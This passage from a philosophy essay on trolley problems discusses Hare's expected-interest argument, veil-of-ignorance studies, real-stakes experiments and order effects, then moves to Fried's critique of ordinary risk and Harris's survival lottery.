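Caspar Hare argues in *Should we wish well to all?* (2016) that in such situations you should do what is best for everyone in expectation. He concludes that theories that sometimes forbid this, including constraint-based deontology, are mistaken. His argument goes beyond the general *ex ante* one about the voluntary lottery. He starts from the idea that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests when you are dealing only with that person. He then argues that many such dealings with individuals may make up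 a single dealing with a group.

Suppose, in a variation of the case, that only one of the six suitcases contains a person, Ann, and the others contain sand. If you push the top one, it will stop the trolley, and Ann will die only if she is inside it. You would surely push, because this makes her much more likely to survive. The decision resembles performing a risky operation on an unconscious patient. Now suppose the other five suitcases contain people instead of sand. Each has the same prospects as Ann, so you have the same reason to push for each person's sake. If pushing is right for the sake of each, it is hard to see how it could be wrong to do it for all six.

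A critic can reply that the case with all six people differs from the case with Ann alone. When Ann is alone, the push can kill only the person it is meant to benefit. With six people, you are certain to kill someone, and you use that person's body to save the other five, even though the risk to Ann is the same. This is a real difference, but none of the six would want you to refrain from pushing because of it.

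Fake Noûs goes on to claim that if you should push the suitcase, you should also push the man in the ordinary case. Many people who would push the suitcase will resist this. Suppose you open the suitcase before acting and find Ann, whose interests now conflict with those of the other five. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hare's book *The Limits of Kindness* starts from the idea that a minimally decent person sees an improvement in someone's welfare as a reason to prefer it. Before you look, this reason supports the same choice for all six people, but afterwards it does not.

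Changing one's mind after looking sometimes makes sense. An aggregative consequentialist would do so on finding that the person in the top suitcase had more to lose than the other five put together. But if all six have equally good lives ahead of them, a deontologist who would push before looking and refuse afterwards changes his mind *whoever* he finds, and he knows this in advance. All six people therefore have reason to hope that he leaves the suitcase shut, even though he could open it without effort and would learn only the name of the person inside.

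A deontologist can avoid this odd result by refusing to push in either case. Someone who is more certain that pushing the visible man is wrong than that pushing the suitcase is right can accept the link between the cases and conclude that pushing the suitcase is also wrong. But refusing to push the suitcase denies all six people a better chance of survival. This is a greater drawback than deontologists face in the ordinary Footbridge case, where the man on the bridge has good reason to be grateful for their refusal.

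### Behind the veil of ignorance

In Hare's case, you really do not know who will die, whereas participants in experiments on the *veil of ignorance* only imagine not knowing which of the affected people they will be. Rawls used such a veil to choose principles for a just society, and he thought it would lead people to reject utilitarianism. *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2017) reported the opposite effect in three early experiments, two of which used Footbridge.

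*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) asked people to consider what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of those involved, and then to judge the ordinary dilemma. Those who had done the exercise were more likely to choose the option that saved more lives, in the philosophical dilemma and in a medical one. They also gave more utilitarian answers about policy for self-driving cars, and more often chose the more effective of two charities when donating real money. The researchers tested whether people were merely sticking to their first answer, had become used to thinking about probabilities, or were responding to any exercise in taking other people's perspectives, and none of these explained the results.

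The exercise plainly influences people, but it is less clear that it improves their judgement. It works best at removing selfish bias. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues ran two studies, of 414 and 1,276 people, on who should get scarce ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic. When participants imagined not knowing whether they were young or old, they became more willing to save younger patients. Older participants, who stood to lose from that policy, went from opposing it to supporting it. It is reasonable to think that self-interest had influenced their earlier answers.

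People who read about Footbridge, however, are neither on the bridge nor on the track, so they have no obvious selfish reason to protect the heavy man. The exercise must affect them in some other way. It may make the five workmen more vivid, which would correct a bias if people usually identify with the man they would have to push. Or it may lead them to treat a conflict between six people as a gamble for one person. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six will naturally prefer a five in six chance of survival to one in six, without considering whether it is permissible to use the man on the bridge.

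In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings further support consequentialism. But when everyone has an equal chance of being in each position, the option with the greatest sum always gives each person the best prospects, so people behind the veil will favour consequentialism whenever they reason well about their own interests. Critics who reject the comparison between one person's gamble and a sacrifice imposed on another therefore have no reason to be surprised or persuaded by the results. The man in Footbridge was never at the same risk as the five, since he was safe until somebody thought of using him to stop the trolley.

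## How much weight judgements about invented cases can bear

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) placed 192 students in front of two cages in a laboratory at Ghent University, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal electric shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a written description of the same choice.

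The arguments about the surgeon, the bystander and the footbridge all depend on judgements about imagined acts, so it matters whether people would answer differently if the acts were real. In the laboratory, 16 per cent of the students did not press the button, compared with 34 per cent of those who only imagined the situation.

### Choices with real victims

One or two weeks before the laboratory session, the students had also judged ten written trolley-style dilemmas. Those who approved more of sacrificing one person to save several were not reliably more likely to press the button, but they pressed it faster and felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision.

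Many students suspected a trick, and on average they said they had been 55 per cent sure that no shock would come. This damages the experiment less than it might seem, because for a student who thought the shock had a 45 per cent chance of being real, pressing the button still reduced the expected number of shocked mice from 2.25 to 0.45. Only 12 students were certain that the shocks were fake, and leaving the sceptics out did not change the results.

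The use of mice as victims is a bigger problem. Nozick discussed the view that utilitarianism is right for animals and Kantian ethics for people. Someone who holds that view can press the button without hesitation and still think that nobody may kill one person to save five. Bostyn and colleagues answer that people treat animals much as they treat human outsiders, and that students' empathy for mice made no difference to their choices. Neither point shows that the students thought a mouse had a right not to be harmed.

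The ten written dilemmas reliably predicted choices about the imagined mice but not about the real ones. In *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) point out that this does not establish that the two links differ. They tested for a difference and found none. In their reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this and say that they had too few participants to detect such a difference. The experiment therefore leaves open whether imagined choices predict other imagined choices better than they predict real ones.

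Other critics questioned what the experiment was for. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) pointed out that few people ever face such a choice, but we often judge those who do. Plunkett and Greene (2019) argued in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best* that the contrast between turning the trolley and pushing the man is what makes trolley dilemmas interesting. The mouse experiment could not test that contrast, because every student had only a button to press. Colman, Gold and Pulford objected in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had already studied real choices, such as which children in an orphanage would receive meals. Bostyn and Roets answered that those choices only redistributed a benefit that the researchers had provided.

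Bostyn's group later used human victims and real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) describes two studies in which 794 participants each decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or give it to a third person instead. To choose the third person, participants had to go over to them, make eye contact and press a button attached to their shoulder, Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Participants' answers to written dilemmas two weeks earlier only modestly predicted these choices. After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third changed their decision, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. Others gave reasons that fit neither of the usual theories, for example that two people in pain at least have each other.

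*Ends versus Means* (Bénabou, Falk and Henkel, 2024) compared real and imaginary decisions about saving lives. The researchers arranged a donation of 380 euros to treat five people with tuberculosis in one Indian state, which would save one life on average. Participants could redirect the money to another state, where the researchers would triple it and save three lives on average. For some participants, each decision had a one in ten chance of taking effect. For others, the decisions were imaginary. About a quarter of each group refused to redirect the money. The researchers carried out 23 of the decisions, which paid for the treatment of 265 patients.

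The agreement between real and imagined choices in this study is impressive, but the choice is closer to Foot's scarce drug than to her tram. Someone who redirects the money does not kill the patient in the first state, who dies of tuberculosis for want of treatment. The researchers acknowledge that "not saving" is the more precise description. The quarter who refused may have thought that the first patients had a claim to money already set aside for them, an objection that does not depend on a constraint against killing.

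In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson 2026), the trolley destroys other participants' one-dollar bonuses. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley questions four or five years earlier. Those who had minimised deaths in every earlier question were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses in every new scenario. But some of the new scenarios had bonuses on only one track, so nobody had to lose anything. In the scenarios that required a sacrifice, the difference was only 7 points and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

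These experiments suggest that imagined choices are a weak guide to what a particular person will do. They give little reason to think that real victims would make people more protective of the one, since people were less protective when the mice were real, and real donations made no difference. The experiments also measure conduct rather than moral judgement. A student may press the button while thinking it wrong, or freeze while thinking it right. Counting the people who would act therefore does not answer Thomson's question, which is what the bystander *may* do.

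### The order of the cases

A judgement should at least stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. In several experiments, people were less willing to turn the trolley in Bystander if they had just considered Footbridge. Considering Bystander first had much less effect on their opinion of pushing the man. S. Matthew Liao and colleagues reported a similar result for Loop in 2012. More people approved of turning the trolley there if they had just read about an ordinary side track than if they had just read about pushing someone. Liao's group concluded that this undermines the use of Loop as evidence. That is awkward for Thomson, who used Loop to reject an account of what it is to use a person as a means.

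Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of cases influenced professional philosophers about as much as people without philosophical training. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect. In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were no less susceptible to it.

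Some of this may come from a reasonable wish to be consistent. After condemning the push, a reader notices that the bystander also kills someone, and so becomes more reluctant to let him turn the trolley. Thomson (2008) would say that this reader has learned something. But a reader who starts with Bystander seldom then approves of the push. If consistency were the only motive, people should sometimes revise their view of Footbridge too. More likely, they hold the judgement about pushing more firmly and adjust the weaker one to fit it.

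Order effects are therefore a serious problem for anyone who relies on a fine distinction between Loop and a nearby case. They help aggregative consequentialists much less, because aggregative consequentialists need people to be wrong about Footbridge and the surgeon, and judgements about those cases are more stable. Stable judgements can still be mistaken, and debunking arguments like Greene's try to show that these are.

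### Adding options

Peter Unger argued in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) that even the firm judgements change when an agent has more choices. In one of his cases, an empty trolley is heading for six people, and you have four options:

| What you do | Who dies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The six |
| Turn the trolley onto another track | Three people on that track |
| Send a second trolley into the first | Two passengers in the second trolley |
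| Start a heavy man's motorised roller skates by remote control | The man, whose body stops the trolley |

Unger reported that most people favoured the last option, even though it kills a man by using his body to stop a trolley, as in Footbridge. Unger thinks that people given only two options wrongly see the heavy man as a spectator with no part in the emergency, and that people given more options stop separating him from those on the tracks.

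Kamm reached the opposite judgement in a similar case. Her driver may turn the trolley and kill two people, but may not drop one man in front of it. People may also answer a different question when there are four options. Three of Unger's options involve killing, so a reader may stop asking whether to kill at all and choose the one that kills the fewest people. Someone who thinks all three are wrong can still agree that the last is the least bad by number of deaths. Unger's method would be more convincing if people still approved of the last option when asked about each one separately.

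But suppose you do think you should start the skates. Contraction consistency, the principle behind Barnett's argument for saving the larger island, implies that if you must start them when there are four options, you must also start them when the only alternative is to do nothing. So anyone who accepts Unger's verdict and condemns the push must reject this principle, find a moral difference between starting the skates and pushing, or change one of the two judgements. Thomson's three-option case similarly challenges the judgement that a bystander may turn the trolley. Adding options can reveal a conflict between our judgements without settling which one to give up.

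### What approval of a sacrifice expresses

Psychologists often call approval of killing one person to save five a "utilitarian" judgement. Guy Kahane and colleagues argued in 2015 that the label is misleading. In four studies, people who approved of such sacrifices tended to be more tolerant of unethical business conduct, to score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits and to give less to charity. They were no more likely than others to think that we should make large sacrifices to help distant strangers, as the well-off must under classical utilitarianism. In 2018 the group proposed measuring willingness to harm some people for the sake of others separately from impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

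The real-stakes experiments partly support this. In the mouse study, students with more psychopathic traits approved more of the imagined sacrifices but were no more likely to press the real button. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that those who pressed it were genuinely trying to reduce suffering. Bénabou and colleagues gave the same participants several choices about whether to achieve a good result by objectionable means, such as lying to another participant so that a children's cancer charity would receive 15 euros. People who refused to sacrifice the one patient were only slightly more likely to refuse to lie, and their trolley choices predicted almost none of their other choices. The study found no sign of one group who consistently cared about results and another who consistently kept to principles.

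Lillehammer summarises a later chapter in which Kahane and Jim Everett accept that trolley cases are useful in psychology but think the field has made them too central. They argue that even when the reasoning behind a person's answer resembles part of utilitarianism, it does not carry over to the rest of that person's moral thought.

The popularity of turning the trolley gives consequentialism only limited support. Nine people in ten may approve without any of them adding up well-being, because the same verdict also fits Foot's duties, Thomson's exemption and indifference to the workman. But the surgeon argument against aggregative consequentialism needs only the verdict that the surgeon may not operate, so it does not depend on why anyone would approve.

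### Disagreement among philosophers

Philosophers disagree about the footbridge case, although Thomson wrote as though everyone agreed. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 22 per cent said one ought to push the man and 56 per cent said one ought not to. When asked about turning the trolley, 63 per cent said one ought to and 13 per cent said one ought not to. The rest gave neither answer. Lillehammer reports that Natalie Gold found limited and mixed evidence that answers among people in general differ between cultures.

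The survey asked what one *ought* to do, so a philosopher who thinks that turning the trolley is permissible but optional had no straightforward answer. The 63 per cent may therefore include many who, unlike aggregative consequentialists, would not think it wrong for a bystander to leave the switch alone.

The one in five experts who would push are too many to dismiss as confused. If philosophers who know the cases well disagree about the push, those who condemn it should be less certain than Thomson was. However, philosophers' answers depend partly on the moral theories they already hold. About 31 per cent of philosophers in the same survey accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, and many of those who would push probably do so because their theory tells them to. Some who refuse may also be following a theory. The disagreement is then partly about consequentialism, so counting it as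 fresh evidence on either side would be circular. The more telling result is that fewer philosophers would push than favour consequentialism, which suggests that some who favour the theory hold a version that forbids the push or find the verdict too hard to accept.

### What the stories leave out

The standard cases leave out most of what surrounds a real decision. The agent knows exactly who will live and die, has only two or three options, works under no laws or procedures, and usually has no history with the people involved. Kamm defends this artificiality. The cases separate theories by including an act that one theory permits and another forbids, and such acts seldom occur in ordinary life without complications. Some people recommend spending less time on these hard choices and more on making sure real life offers other options, but she answers that this doesn't help us decide between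 theories. A government might also face the same problem if it had to decide whether to divert a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a country town.

Aggregative consequentialism is especially open to testing by invented cases because it claims to cover every possible act, so its defenders cannot reject a case merely because it is unlikely. But a philosopher can stipulate the facts of a case and still not make readers respond only to those facts. A reader told that the heavy man's body will stop the trolley may accept this and still feel that it wouldn't.

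Suppose the push certainly kills the man and has probability q of saving the five. On average it saves a net 5q − 1 lives, which is more than zero whenever q is above one in five. A reader who condemns the push only because it might fail must implicitly believe that it fails more than four times out of five. Ordinary doubt about whether a body can stop a trolley is not that strong. Hidden doubts about the surgeon are harder to rule out, because a loss of trust in hospitals could lead to many more deaths than the operation prevents.

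Philosophers can also restore the missing features. Thomson made her surgeon the poisoner of his own patients and gave her Mayor an official promise. Foot, by contrast, removed the judge's office to see whether the case remained horrifying. These variants show which judgements depend on what a case omits. The second round of Bostyn's shocks suggests that philosophers should also add repetition to their cases. Many participants saw a difference between two choices with identical totals once one person had already suffered. Aggregative consequentialism must treat those choices alike unless a second shock hurts more than a first, or the uneven distribution makes somebody worse off.

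### When a factor matters only sometimes

The comparison with experiments also encourages what Kagan called the *additive fallacy*. A chemist who finds that a substance has no effect in one test tube may hope that it has none in the next, but moral features may combine in more complicated ways, as the first section explained in discussing Kagan's criticism of Rachels. For example, if a murderer is chasing you towards a hidden pit, you may push him in self-defence or say nothing and let him fall. Killing and letting die seem equally permissible here, but it does not follow that pushing an innocent walker into the pit is no worse than failing to warn him.

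People do not judge cases by simply adding up the effects of their features. In the dilemmas that Greene's group reanalysed, killing someone as a means lowered the average rating more than twice as much when the killer used personal force. If each feature had a fixed effect, the drop would be the same with or without force. This is a fact about psychology, and morality might still be simpler than our reactions. But a philosopher who uses those reactions as evidence cannot also assume that each feature has a fixed effect on them.

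The fallacy threatens explanations of the verdicts more than the verdicts themselves. Suppose Thomson is right that the bystander may turn the trolley in Loop, where he needs the workman's body. Needing someone's body could still matter morally in the surgeon's case in combination with something else, such as the fact that the patients' illness never threatened the young man. Kamm accepts this kind of interaction, which is one reason she uses so many cases. But a theory with enough interacting features can fit any set of judgements. Someone who proposes an interaction therefore needs to explain why the features should affect each other, not just show that the interaction gives the right verdicts.

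### Fried and the problem of ordinary risk

Barbara Fried objects more to the choice of subject than to the answers. Lillehammer quotes her complaint about "the intellectual hegemony of the trolley problem", by which she means a style of moral philosophy in which a few people choose between a few acts with fixed outcomes. Most of the harm people do to one another comes instead from driving, building, manufacturing and treating the sick, where each act is useful and carries a small risk to people whom nobody can name in advance. Fried thinks philosophers have concentrated on rare cases of certain death and left this ordinary problem largely unsolved. She suspects that when they do address it, they usually fall back on weighing total costs and benefits.

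An ambulance service shows why the problem is hard for those who accept a constraint against killing. Suppose that driving ambulances fast through a city saves 50 patients a year and kills one pedestrian. Most people would keep the service. If the constraint forbade any act that might kill an innocent person, it would forbid every journey. If it applied only to acts with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing, a driver would be permitted to take a 1 in 1,000 chance 1,000 times, and would then be 63 per cent likely to kill somebody. And if a killing were justified only when it saved at least 1,000 lives, as in the earlier example of a threshold, applying the same ratio to risks would rule out the ambulance service, because it saves only 50 people for each one it kills.

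An aggregative consequentialist simply compares 50 lives with one. This is an advantage that trolley cases don't show, because they contain no ordinary risks. But even if the comparison is right for ambulances, it may be wrong for the surgeon considering a transplant.

Lillehammer reports that Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless try to extend the constraint to risk. They regard exposure to risk as a kind of harm in itself, and they think innocent people have a right against it that other considerations can override. They also argue that if some version of the doctrine of double effect is sound, so is a version for probabilities, which makes a risk harder to justify when the agent's plan involves the people at risk. The ambulance driver's plan does not involve them, since it would work better if the streets were empty. But on this view a single fast journey infringes the rights of everybody it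 passes, and Nelkin and Rickless need to explain why 50 patients override all of these rights so easily. If the explanation is that the benefits are greater than the risks, Fried can say that cost-benefit analysis is what justifies the journey.

Self-driving cars raise the same issue. Lillehammer describes Sven Nyholm's view that comparing their crashes with trolley cases is useful partly because the differences show what matters. One difference is that a manufacturer has to choose how its cars will respond to many possible accidents, long before anyone knows which of them will happen or who will be in the road.

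### The lottery as a policy

Some of these complaints don't apply to Harris's lottery. It is a standing arrangement with rules and officials, and before each draw everybody faces a small risk instead of a certain fate. Fried could hardly object that it ignores ordinary risk, since the patients defend it mainly by promising that everyone will be safer.

Because the survival lottery is an institution, it cannot use all the stipulations that protect a trolley case from objections. A bystander with a few seconds to act may have only two options, but a society that runs a lottery for years has time to look for others. It could take organs from the dead without asking, as Harris later proposed, pay living donors, or limit the lottery to the sick. An aggregative consequentialist should support the lottery only if it does better than all of these, and Harris mainly compares it with doing nothing.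 The objection that a dishonest programmer might rig the draw is also relevant, since an institution has to be run by people.

A survival lottery would also be repeated, and an equal draw ignores who has already suffered, so it might select a woman whose brother died as a donor the year before. Participants who moved the second shock to spare those already hurt would probably want to exempt her. Exempting the families of earlier donors would slightly raise everyone else's risk without changing the number of deaths, and it might well reduce total grief. The common wish to share burdens and a concern for total well-being could therefore both support the exemption.

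Kagan's warning applies to the patients' argument as well as to their critics' arguments. Even if killing and letting die are equally bad when the medicine is on the shelf, they may differ when the only medicine is inside another person.

The ambulances also make a better comparison for the lottery than a single trolley does. In the population of one million, a lottery with four patients to a donor kills 75 people a year and saves all 300 patients who would have died. Suppose an ambulance service also saves 300 people a year but kills 75 pedestrians. In both schemes everyone has the same small risk of being one of the 75, and officials can be practically certain that some people will die. People would demand slower ambulances, but if slower driving caused more deaths than it prevented, many who reject the lottery outright would hesitate to abolish the service. The numbers and risks are the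 same in both schemes, so they can't explain this difference in judgement. The remaining difference is that the lottery saves patients only if a surgeon kills the person whose number came up, whereas no ambulance driver has to set out to hit a particular pedestrian.
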